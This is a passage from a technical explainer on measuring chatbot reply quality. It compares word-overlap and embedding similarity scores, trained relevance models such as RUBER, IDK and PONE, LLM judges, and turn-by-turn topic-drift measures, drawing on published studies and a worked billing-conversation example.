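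| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations was distinguishable from zero. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves correlated with each other at about 0.95 on both collections. This is a demanding standard, because averaging over 11 or 12 people removes most individual quirks, and a single rater would have done worse. The metrics' correlations are also imprecise, with only 100 responses per collection. Even so, the test should have been easy, because one response in five was a random message and a metric that only recognised those would have had a clearly positive correlation.

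BLEU-2 had the highest correlation on Twitter, but part of that correlation came from features that hardly affect meaning. It fell from 0.36 to 0.20 after the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the".

The main cause of the poor results is that one context allows many good replies. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone suggests seeing a film. The reference answer declines and proposes something active, while the chatbot accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are fine, but they share no words and say opposite things. Better embeddings help match replies that say the same thing in different words, so they can't solve this problem.

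Embedding metrics can also give a bad response a high score. In one of the Twitter conversations, a user felt sad and asked whether the other person really wanted to hear the long story. In the reference answer, the other person replied that they had all day and wrote "youre welcome". A program responded "i'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks. People rated this response badly, but the embedding metrics scored it highly, probably because it and the reference answer both contain "i" and "happy" and "welcome" have similar embeddings.

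Collecting more reference answers helps some metrics more than others. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had people write five relevant replies to each of about 19,000 contexts. They tested whether metrics could separate these replies from random ones taken from other conversations. When they compared each reply with four reference answers instead of one, the correlation with relevance rose from 0.29 to 0.39 for BERTScore and from 0.24 to 0.35 for vector extrema, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 for the embedding average. With four reference answers, BERTScore sorted 69% of replies correctly, which is a weak result given that guessing would get 50% and random replies are usually on another subject.

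### More recent comparisons

Chatbots have improved since 2016, but researchers still report overlap scores, and two more recent studies compared these scores with other kinds of judgement. *When Metrics Disagree* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined medical advice. The researchers further trained a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on about 5,000 doctor–patient exchanges generated by ChatGPT. They then compared both versions' responses with the answers in the exchanges. On 84 exchanges, the retrained version scored higher on every overlap metric. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 0.18 to 0.22 and METEOR from 0.10 to 0.12. BLEU rose by 549%, but only from 0.003 to 0.022 on a scale that goes up to 1.

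The researchers also used an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate responses. GPT-4 rated 20 pairs of responses from 1 to 5 and gave the retrained version slightly lower scores for accuracy (2.65 versus 2.80), relevance (2.60 versus 2.75), helpfulness and comprehensiveness. Chance could explain all of these differences, so they don't show that retraining made the model worse. The overlap probably rose because the model learned the style of the made-up answers, which it could do without giving better advice. But no doctor rated the responses, and 20 pairs are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

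Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, did collect human ratings. They studied LAPDOG, a chatbot that plays a character and looks up short stories to add detail to the character's life. Its developers had used overlap scores both to train it and to show that it beat a version without the stories. For 20 conversations, two people (one of them Traum) and two LLM judges rated LAPDOG's reply, the simpler version's reply and the original human reply. The table gives Pearson correlations between ratings or scores, averaged over the sources of replies. F1 is another score based on shared words.

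| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.44 |
| A person with an LLM judge | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| A person with F1 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| A person with BLEU | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| A person with ROUGE-L | −0.01 to 0.13 |

LLM judges' ratings correlated with people's at around 0.4, which Zhang and Traum overstate as very high agreement. Still, the judges, unlike the overlap scores, agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Each underlying correlation is based on only 20 replies and could easily be off by 0.2, but the pattern matches the one from 2016. The people rated the simpler version higher than LAPDOG, 2.83 to 2.45 out of 5, but this gap could also be due to chance.

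Both studies tested only word overlap, so they don't show how well current embeddings would do. Better embeddings would probably narrow the gap where replies paraphrase the reference answer, but they would still give a low score to a good reply that says something different.

### Comparing the response with the question

A reference-free metric can compare the response with the user's message instead, on the assumption that a relevant reply will be about the same things as the question.

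The trouble is that the text most similar to a question is the question itself. Suppose that a question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A chatbot that simply repeats the question gets the same embedding and a cosine of 1. A useful answer might have the embedding (0.4, 0.3, 0.87), where the third number stands for information that the question didn't contain. The first two numbers are in the same proportion as in the question, so the answer is on exactly the right subject. Its cosine with the question is:

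(0.8×0.4 + 0.6×0.3 + 0×0.87) / (1 × 1.003) = 0.50

In this simplified picture, the cosine equals s / √(s² + n²), where s is the amount of content the answer shares with the question and n is the amount of new content. For a fixed s, every increase in n lowers the score. People ask questions to get new content, so the metric lowers an answer's score for the content that makes it useful. Real embeddings don't keep shared and new content in separate positions, so the penalty is less regular.

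The billing conversation has the same problem. B2 repeats the phrase "double charge" from U2 and the word "subscription" from U1 but resolves nothing. B3 answers U3, "OK. So will I get my money back?", but shares no words with it. An embedding would connect "refund" with "money back", so B3 wouldn't score zero, but the waiting time and three steps it adds would make it less similar to the question. A cosine could easily rank B2 above B3, although a careful reader would rank B3 higher. Comparing B3 with the whole context would raise its score, because U1 contains the word "refund", but a response that repeated the customer's complaint in full would gain even more.

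*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that responses made by copying parts of the context got competitive scores, sometimes higher than those of human replies. The metrics in that study were models trained to judge responses, so a more elaborate method does not necessarily prevent copied responses from scoring well.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight search programs that use embeddings to find texts that answer a question. For example, the programs had to choose between two texts to answer who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. One text repeated the game's name twice and then said it had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, but surrounded that sentence with eight others on an unrelated subject. Across 250 such pairs, the programs gave the text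 with the answer the higher score in only 0.4% to 8% of cases.

Fayyaz and colleagues designed this test to be as hard as possible, and few chatbots surround their answers with unrelated sentences. When the two texts differed only in whether their opening sentence contained the answer, the better programs tended to give a higher score to the one with the answer. So the programs can detect an answer, but repeated names and a short text can easily outweigh it.

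### Negation, numbers and length

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) measured how similar embedding models rate a sentence and its negation. In one example, Cao used nine models to compare "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight models rated the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and one of these gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. The ninth rated them equal.

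That example is worse than usual. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases, but the negation was closer in almost a quarter. How much this matters depends on the comparison. "You will get a refund" and "You will not get a refund" are equally relevant to U3, so they should get the same relevance score. But if one is the reference answer and the other is the response, a high similarity score hides a serious mistake. Overlap metrics have the same weakness. In an example from Zhang and Traum, BLEU gives 89 out of 100 to a chatbot response that says it loves going to Disney World every year but begins with "No" where the reference answer has "Yes".

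Embeddings handle numbers even less reliably. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The test was repeated with numbers in 17 other formats. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for any model and format was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8. With four-digit numbers, the average was exactly 50%. If the refund time in B3 had been fifty to seventy days, a similarity score might hardly have changed.

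Length also affects similarity scores. Fayyaz and colleagues found that a sentence containing the answer scored higher alone than when the rest of its document followed it. A single embedding represents the whole text, so additional material weakens the match. A chatbot that answers a question and then adds a necessary warning may therefore score lower than one that omits the warning.

Word-overlap scores can be lower when a response and its reference answer differ more in length. In the Twitter data, BLEU-2 averaged 0.074 when the two differed by only a few words, and 0.042 when they differed by more. The volunteers rated both groups about the same, at 2.66 and 2.57, and the embedding average didn't differ reliably between them either.

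### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Developers often set a threshold for cosine similarity, such as 0.8, and treat anything above it as a match. But the result depends heavily on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six widely used models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings converted to a 0–1 scale. People rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher, while the cosine was that high for 17.5% of pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 (very similar) with one model and 0.19 (barely related) with another.

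The models were much better at ranking pairs. Their Spearman correlations with the human ratings were all between 0.81 and 0.86. This high agreement is consistent with the poor results for chatbots, because people here rated similarity itself, which a cosine measures, while people in the dialogue studies rated whether a reply was good.

Since the cosines already rank pairs well, Tacheny leaves the embeddings unchanged and converts each model's cosines to the human scale. The method fits a rising curve to several thousand rated pairs, so that the converted score approximates the rating people would give. Before conversion, people also rated 29% to 73% of the pairs scoring above 0.8 at 0.8 or higher, depending on the model. After conversion, the figure was 79% to 86% for all six models. The converted scores did not match human ratings on two datasets where raters had followed different instructions.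 A developer would therefore need ratings of their own kind of text and a new curve for every new model.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) also gives a theoretical reason for caution by showing that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in some simple linear models. For example, a model might predict whether a person will like a film by multiplying each of the person's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adding the results. If two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. If we double the first number for every film and halve it for every person, the films become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.6. All the predictions stay the same, so they give no reason to prefer one cosine over the other. Many text-embedding models learn by adjusting cosines directly, which makes them less vulnerable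 to this problem, but Steck and colleagues warn that training choices can have unintended effects on cosines in more complex models too.

### Where similarity still works

Similarity scores work best when the developer wants to measure similarity itself, as in finding near-duplicates, such as hundreds of customers reporting the same double charge in different words, or a chatbot giving the same reply twice. A wrong match does little harm if a person reads the groups afterwards, but more if the program acts on it, as some systems do when they reuse a stored answer for a new question that resembles an old one. Even after Tacheny's conversion, roughly one match in five or six was wrong by the human standard. A question about a $15 charge may look almost identical to one about $150.

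Very low similarity between a response and the whole context can also help find replies about a completely different subject. Liu and colleagues suggest treating the embedding metrics as measures of whether a response is on topic. Developers can make the same comparison over many turns to see whether a conversation is drifting. But a high score is no evidence that the response answered the question.

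Comparison with a reference answer makes more sense when the correct content is fixed and only the wording can vary. In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) studied programs that turn a fixed instruction, such as "inform: food = Chinese", into a sentence. On one set of restaurant dialogues, the word-embedding metrics reached Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.45 with human ratings, about twice the Twitter figures. On another set they reached about 0.30. People agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.65 on the first set and 0.81 on the second.

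The absolute scores in that study were also misleading. A program that picked a random stored sentence of the right type still got an embedding average of 0.96 to 0.98. On one of the two sets, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the ratings was positive while its Spearman correlation was negative, which can happen when a few very bad sentences determine the fitted line. Narrowing the task leaves fewer possible good replies, but it doesn't make the metric sensitive to the details that matter. If a user asks how long refunds take, for example, a developer could use similarity to find the sentence in the response that gives the waiting time, then use an ordinary program to check the number of days against the company's rules.

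## Relevance: models trained or prompted to judge whether a reply fits

A relevance model takes a context and a response and estimates how well the response fits. Unlike a similarity score, it can in principle distinguish answering a question from repeating it. Researchers build such models either by training a fairly small neural network on ordinary conversations or by prompting a large language model to judge the fit. Neither method needs a reference answer. The trained models came first and need much less computation to run, but their quality depends heavily on where their examples of bad replies come from.

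### Learning relevance without human ratings

A network can learn to judge relevance from any collection of conversations, without human ratings. A program pairs each context with the reply that followed it, labelled 1, and with a reply drawn at random from another conversation, labelled 0, and trains the network to tell them apart. The original reply presumably fits the context, and the random one almost certainly doesn't.

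The network outputs a probability, p, that a reply is the true one. Its error is −ln(p) on a true reply and −ln(1 − p) on a random one. A p of 0.9 therefore adds 0.11 to the total error if the reply is true and 2.30 if it is random. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total error, and p then serves as the relevance score for any new reply.

Another version works with distances between embeddings. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, train a small model on triplets, each made up of a context c, a fitting reply f and a wrong reply w. The error for one triplet, called the triplet loss, is:

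loss = max(d(c, f) − d(c, w) + 0.5, 0)

Here d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), and 0.5 is the margin by which the fitting reply should be closer. If the fitting reply is at a distance of 0.3 and the wrong one at 0.6, the loss is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training pulls the fitting reply closer and pushes the wrong one away. Once the wrong reply is at 0.9, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is 0 and the triplet has no further effect.

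After this training, a question's embedding should lie near those of the texts that usually follow it, as well as those of its own paraphrases. But if the same network embeds both the context and the response, a response that copies the context word for word still gets a distance of 0, because identical texts have identical embeddings. A network that processes the two texts together can avoid this in principle, although metrics of that kind have also given high scores to copied replies.

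### From RUBER to "I don't know"

Tao and colleagues' RUBER (2018) combined a relevance model, trained with random replies as wrong examples, with a comparison to a reference answer. Ghazarian and colleagues' BERT-RUBER (2019) used a small network trained on BERT embeddings. In USR (2020), Mehri and Eskenazi scored several qualities separately. For relevance, they further trained the underlying language model on the kind of conversations it would judge and added a description of the topic to the context.

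Other researchers built metrics that don't use wrong replies. Pang and colleagues used the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigns to a response, given the context. Mehri and Eskenazi's metric, FED, uses the probability that a language model assigns to complaints such as "Why are you changing the topic?" as the next turn. The more likely the complaint, the lower the response's relevance score.

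Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022) proposed a simple metric called IDK in *Relevance in Dialogue*. They left BERT unchanged and took the 768 numbers it uses to judge whether one passage follows another, a task from its original training. IDK multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. They needed only 3,750 conversations to set the weights, and used "i don't know" as the wrong reply for every context.

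IDK also penalises large weights, which pushed most of them close to zero. When Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz kept only the seven numbers with the largest weights and set the other 761 to zero, BERT was still as good at recognising consecutive sentences in three collections of text. They suggest that a single wrong reply is enough to train IDK because so few numbers matter.

On film dialogue, IDK's Spearman correlation with human relevance ratings was 0.58. Replacing "i don't know" with random replies raised it only to 0.61, and lowered the correlation on two of the three other collections. So the random replies added little to what BERT already contained. However, training always pushes the score for "i don't know" towards zero, even though it is a relevant answer to some questions, such as "Do you know when the shop closes?"

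### What random wrong replies fail to teach

Suppose a training set contains U1 of the billing conversation, in which the customer reports a double charge and asks for a refund. The true reply is "Yes, I've refunded the second charge", and the random one is "The museum opens at ten on Sundays." The true reply is on the right subject and answers the request, while the random one does neither. If every training example is like this, a model can get them all right by checking only the subject, which is easier than checking whether the reply answers the message.

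B2 is on topic but does not answer the request, and this training set contains no replies of that kind. A model that has learned to match topics will give both B1 and B2 high scores.

*PONE* (Lan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a large error by such a model. In response to "Tell me a little bit about yourself please", a chatbot wrote "Ok, thank you very much", which could follow many requests but doesn't answer this one. BERT-RUBER scored the reply 0.99 out of 1, whereas people gave it an average of 0.20.

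Lan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by choosing wrong replies that resemble the true one. Their program, PONE, draws a number of candidates at random and calculates the cosine similarity of each to the true reply. It then picks candidate i with probability

pᵢ = e^(cosᵢ/t) / (e^(cos₁/t) + e^(cos₂/t) + …)

where a small t favours the most similar candidates. In one of their examples, the true reply is "Weather reports say it is going to rain for a week". A random wrong reply is "It has been conquered by many people in history", while a closer one is "It may rain again later today". If their similarities to the true reply were 0.6 and 0.9, the closer reply would be chosen 57% of the time with t = 1 and 95% of the time with t = 0.1. PONE worked best with t between 0.05 and 0.1.

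This method can mislabel good replies. "It may rain again later today" would be a relevant answer to a question about the weather, but training would treat it as wrong. In billing conversations, the reply most similar to "I've refunded the second charge" might be "I've refunded the extra payment", which training would also treat as wrong. PONE partly offsets this by generating five more replies for each context and labelling most of them as right. A filtering step removes that label from replies the model rates as doubtful.

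Lan and colleagues tested the parts separately on four sets of 100 chatbot responses, two in English and two in Chinese, which three volunteers had rated for overall quality. The Spearman correlation with the ratings averaged 0.37 for BERT-RUBER, 0.43 with closer wrong replies alone, 0.48 with additional right replies alone and 0.50 with the complete method. The closer wrong replies therefore helped less than the additional right ones, and with 100 responses per set, the size of their gain is very uncertain. The complete method's correlation was only 0.34 and 0.32 for two other chatbots when the context contained several turns.

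Having people write the wrong replies avoids labelling good replies as wrong. Sai and colleagues had people write irrelevant replies that reuse words from the context. For example, when a teacher tells a parent "I enjoy having your daughter in my class", one wrong reply is "I enjoy listening jazz music in my free time." They also collected multiple reference answers, which served to test similarity scores, and built DEB, a version of BERT that they first trained on a large number of Reddit conversations.

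Zhao and colleagues trained their small model on these written wrong replies. On new examples from the same collection, it accepted 91.8% of the fitting replies and rejected 90.3% of the wrong ones, so a model can learn to look beyond shared words. But the wrong replies in the test were written in the same way as those in training. B2 differs from them because it takes up the customer's complaint and even offers an explanation. A model would probably need examples of evasive replies to learn to reject it.

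### Looking for the turns that prompted the reply

In *CausalScore*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that specific earlier turns cause a relevant reply. In their example, the question "how much is the rent?" prompts the answer that it is $200 a month. They had people mark such causes in 2,444 context-reply pairs and trained two classifiers on the annotations.

CausalScore uses two classifiers. The first estimates the probability that the response depends on each turn in the context, and CausalScore keeps the turns above 0.5. The second takes the kept turns two at a time and estimates the probability that the response still depends on one, given the other. The final score is the average of the two classifiers' mean probabilities. Suppose that for B3, the first classifier gives U1 0.8, U3 0.9 and every other turn less than 0.5. The mean for the two kept turns is 0.85. If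 the second classifier's mean is 0.75, B3 scores (0.85 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.80.

Feng and colleagues compared the scores with 1,800 human judgements about which of two responses was better, and they report that CausalScore matched the judgements more closely than existing metrics did. That is promising, but CausalScore only partly solves the problem with B2. The first classifier still learns from random replies from other conversations, and its right examples include every reply paired with the turn just before it. The averages also cover only the turns that pass the 0.5 threshold, so ignoring the other turns doesn't lower a response's score. B2 could score well for its link to U2 even though it disregards the refund request in U1.

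### The same metric on different conversations

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz tested existing relevance metrics on four collections of English dialogue in which people had rated the responses for relevance. In the film dialogue, half the responses are the original lines and half are random lines from other scenes. In the reading-based chats, where pairs of people discussed material they had been given, the responses come from people or a neural network. The responses in the language-learning dialogues come from an older type of neural network, and those in the last collection come from people and two chatbots. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating.

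| Metric | Film dialogue | Reading-based chats | Language-learning dialogues | Chats with people and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of average word embeddings | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 probability | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| FED | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.15 |
| BERT trained with random wrong replies | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| IDK | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The GPT-2 metric had one of the best results in the table on the language-learning dialogues, whose ratings its developers had collected, but on the reading-based chats it tended to give better responses lower scores. FED had a positive correlation only on the collection that came with it. GRADE, which represents the flow of topics as a graph, was just as uneven, with a correlation of 0.70 on the language-learning dialogues and 0.00 on the reading-based chats.

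IDK's correlations varied least, but they still ranged from 0.18 to 0.58. The highest was on the film dialogue, where half the responses were random lines. BERT was originally trained to spot such lines, with random sentences used as wrong continuations. The correlations were much lower where most responses came from people or chatbots taking part in the conversation, so that many were at least on topic. A metric that mainly matches topics would be expected to show this pattern, although the collections also differ in length, style and rating scale.

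More training data didn't solve the problem, since the BERT model trained on all of the reading-based chats did about as well as one trained on 3,750 of them. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on 10 datasets and under different conditions, such as short and long dialogues. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz recommend that developers collect some human relevance ratings for their own kind of conversation before choosing a metric. For a billing chatbot, the rated replies should include some that are on topic but don't answer the question, because this is the failure that matters and a test with random replies would miss it.

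### Prompting a large language model as a judge

An LLM judge needs no training on wrong replies, because the developer can describe relevance in words. The prompt usually defines the quality, explains each point on the scale, supplies the text to judge and specifies the answer format. In *M3-DuplexBench*, Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026) used such prompts to score transcripts from spoken dialogue systems. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each response separately for relevance and correctness.

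| Score | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Relevant and responsive | Correct, or equivalent in meaning to the reference answer |
| 1 | Partly relevant, vague, generic or incomplete | Partly correct, vague or incomplete |
| 0 | Irrelevant, or not a meaningful response | Incorrect, unsupported or not an answer |

The relevance prompt tells the judge to disregard factual correctness, and only the correctness prompt includes a reference answer. In one test, a system called PersonaPlex was asked which country the physicist Lise Meitner lived in early in her life. It answered Mexico after one of its own earlier answers had taken the conversation off course, and Austria when given the correct conversation history. Both answers address the question, but only Austria is correct.

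Fukuda and colleagues' averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, show the separation clearly. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, seven English systems scored 56 to 78 for relevance but only 17 to 26 for correctness. When PersonaPlex received the correct conversation history instead of the question alone, its correctness score rose from 15.7 to 33.0, while its relevance rose only from 76.9 to 82.0. A developer looking only at relevance would have missed most of the improvement. Some responses were cut off after ten seconds, which may have lowered both scores, and Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have made mistakes.

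A model trained on right and random replies has no category for incomplete replies like B2, but a judge that reads the whole context could give B2 a 1, the middle of the relevance scale. However, the relevance prompt in M3-DuplexBench contains only the user's latest message, so the judge would not see the refund request in U1 and might give B2 a 2.

The definition of relevance affects the result as much as the context does. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) instruct judges to mark a chatbot as irrelevant if it suddenly changes the subject or says something unrelated to the prompt. B1 and B2 never leave the subject of billing, so a judge following this definition would mark neither. The judges' instructions also include a separate label, "incoherent", for chatbots that forget or misunderstand what the user said earlier, and B2 might get that one. Two judges using different definitions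 can therefore correctly report different amounts of irrelevance in the same conversations.

### Scoring a whole conversation with a sliding window

A judge can read a long conversation in overlapping sections. Promptfoo's *Conversation Relevance* describes how a tool for testing language-model applications does this. The tool moves a window along the conversation, and a judge decides whether the chatbot's response is relevant within each window. The conversation's score is the fraction of windows that pass.

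The default window holds five exchanges, each a user's message and the chatbot's reply. A shorter conversation counts as one window, so the billing conversation, which has three exchanges, can score only 0 or 1. The judge might pass it because B3 is useful, or fail it because B1 and B2 are not. Judging each reply separately in its full context would be more informative, and would probably give no, no and yes, for a score of 0.33.

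Shortening the window would produce more verdicts but remove context. With a window of one exchange, the judge would again assess B2 without the refund request. Even five exchanges can be too few if the user made the original request ten exchanges earlier. Developers can also set the passing score. Promptfoo's default is 0.5, which lets a chatbot pass with irrelevant responses in half the windows.

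### How closely judges agree with people

Zhao and colleagues compared LLM judges with human ratings on 1,800 responses, 600 from each of three collections of casual conversation. Three people rated each response from 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and how well it used facts from the context. The researchers averaged these ratings, so the results concern overall quality, of which relevance is only a part. G-Eval and Chiang and Lee's method are published ways of prompting a judge, and DRE is the researchers' own combination of a judge and a small model they trained. The table gives Spearman correlations.

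| Metric | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 with G-Eval | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 with Chiang and Lee's method | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 with Chiang and Lee's method | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| DRE with Claude 3 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The judges' scores matched human ratings much better than word overlap did. On DailyDialog++, changing the prompt raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.41 to 0.58, while replacing GPT-3.5 with Claude 3 under the better prompt added only 0.03. A study that reports using GPT-3.5 as a judge but not the prompt therefore omits a detail that can matter more than the choice of model.

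Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of model because they make different mistakes. On the written replies in DailyDialog++, GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the wrong ones but accepted only 80.4% of the fitting ones. The small model accepted 91.8% of the fitting replies. Training on the same collection gave it an advantage, but it was still useful for correcting GPT-4, which was too strict about unexpected answers.

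DRE includes the small model's results in the judge's prompt and then uses them to adjust the judge's score. The adjustment depends on 1 − distance + probability, where the distance runs from 0 for the closest response to 1 for the furthest. For example, a fitting reply with a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 1.7, while a wrong one with 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.3. The judge also outputs an estimate of how much the small model influenced it, which is used in the calculation. Adding the small model's results to the prompt without adjusting the score afterwards often made the scores worse.

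In one example from DRE, the question is "How was your weekend trip to Paris?" and the response praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. The judge alone gave the response 4.3 out of 5, while the combined method gave it 1.2. This is a chosen example, but it shows that a fluent, enthusiastic response can get a high score despite describing the wrong trip.

Mendonça and colleagues found lower agreement on more recent chatbots. They generated conversations between eight chatbots and language models playing the users, and selected 600 in English, Chinese, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Language professionals marked specific problems and rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5. Twelve LLM judges followed the same instructions, and their Pearson correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.49 for OpenAI's o3. Zhang and Traum found similar correlations,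 around 0.4, for judges of a role-playing chatbot.

These results differ from those in DRE partly because the tasks differ. DRE included wrong responses that people or GPT-4 had written on purpose, which are easier to identify than a small lapse somewhere in a long conversation. The raters in Mendonça and colleagues' study also often disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any judge can agree with their ratings. In the four languages with two raters, Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.26 to 0.47 for the overall ratings and 0.26 to 0.45 for irrelevance.

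Human disagreement doesn't fully explain the judges' errors, though. Mendonça and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of real problems found with the share of flags that are correct, to measure how well judges found problems. On irrelevance and every other kind of problem except unintelligible responses, people matched one another better than the best judge matched them. On missing empathy and lack of common sense, even the top judges scored below 0.4. The judges did about as well as people at recognising conversations without a given problem, but this is easier because most conversations don't have it.

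Extra reasoning didn't reliably help with overall ratings. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 0.45 and V3 scored 0.32, but GPT-5 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.46 with a medium amount. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test also left out users' objections, a clue that real conversations often provide. Models playing users tend to be cooperative and rarely object, whereas a real customer may write "I asked about the double charge", which shows the judge that the previous reply missed the point.

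### Bias, cost and changes of model

LLM judges can favour longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing. Embedding similarity, by contrast, tends to fall as an answer adds material. A developer can test a judge for length bias by adding an uninformative sentence to B3, such as "We know how important your subscription is to you", and seeing whether B3's relevance score rises.

When a judge compares two responses, it may prefer the one in a particular position, often the first. The usual check is to run each comparison in both orders and count a preference only if it stays the same. Prompts that score one response at a time, like those in M3-DuplexBench, avoid this problem.

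A model used as a judge may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write many of the responses in their test, so they used other models as judges and had native speakers revise the responses. Trained metrics carry a similar risk. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz advise against using IDK for a final evaluation because it may favour chatbots that use the same version of BERT.

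A judge model can also have a less obvious advantage if it helped select the test conversations. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find conversations with problems, then included it among the judges they tested. They acknowledge that their collection over-represents problems that GPT-4.1 can detect. This may have contributed to GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.48, the second highest.

The money and computing time needed depend on the size of the judge and how often it runs. Zhao and colleagues spent about $100 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 for their evaluations. They also ran open models with about 70 billion parameters on a single graphics card, which took around one minute per response, or three minutes for a reasoning model. At one minute each, a million responses would take almost two years on one such card. A sliding window adds computation because the judge reads the same turns several times.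 The small model in DRE has 66 million parameters, took about three hours to train and can score a response with far less computation.

Finally, a judge can change while the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a billing chatbot's average relevance score rises from 67 to 72 the week its developer switches to a new judging model. The chatbot may have improved, or the new judge may score the same replies higher. Before switching, a developer can have both judges score the same stored conversations. If the new judge gives those conversations five more points on average, the apparent improvement probably comes from the judge. Fukuda and colleagues specify the dated version of GPT-5 nano they used, so others can repeat the measurement for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

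## Topical coherence and drift over a whole conversation

Topic drift is gradual movement away from the subject a conversation started with. Relevance scores can miss it because each reply may fit the message before it even as the conversation moves from a refund to bank fees, mortgages and house prices. To measure coherence or drift, a program has to compare turns across the whole conversation. It can compare their embeddings, label their topics, or apply a model trained to recognise coherent conversations.

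### Three drift measures

Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the embeddings of a conversation's n turns. Three simple drift measures are cosine similarities between them:

neighbour similarity at turn t = cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

anchor similarity at turn t = cos(eₜ, e₁)

last-to-first similarity = cos(eₙ, e₁)

The anchor is the turn with which the program compares all the others, here the first.

Suppose the embeddings of four turns are arrows at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Each arrow is 30 degrees from the one before, so neighbour similarity is always cos 30°, or 0.87. Anchor similarity, which compares each later turn with the first, falls from 0.87 to 0.50 to 0. By neighbour similarity alone, the conversation looks equally coherent throughout, although it ends on an unrelated subject.

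Developers often average the neighbour and anchor values over a conversation. The table shows the averages for this conversation and three others.

| Conversation | Angles of the turns | Mean neighbour similarity | Mean anchor similarity | Last-to-first similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 0, 30, 60, 90 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Sudden change | 0, 0, 90, 90 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Digression and return | 0, 90, 90, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
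| Repetition | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradual drift and a sudden change of topic end equally far from the start, but gradual drift has a higher average similarity between neighbouring turns because it has no abrupt break. The conversation with a digression gets a perfect last-to-first score even though half its turns are on another subject. Plotting the values turn by turn shows both the drift and the digression.

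The choice of turns also affects the measurement. "OK" and "Thanks" have almost no subject matter, so their embeddings can be far from those of neighbouring turns even when the subject hasn't changed. A conversation that opens with "Hi" needs a later turn as its anchor. In the billing conversation, U1 works well as the anchor because it states both the problem and the request.

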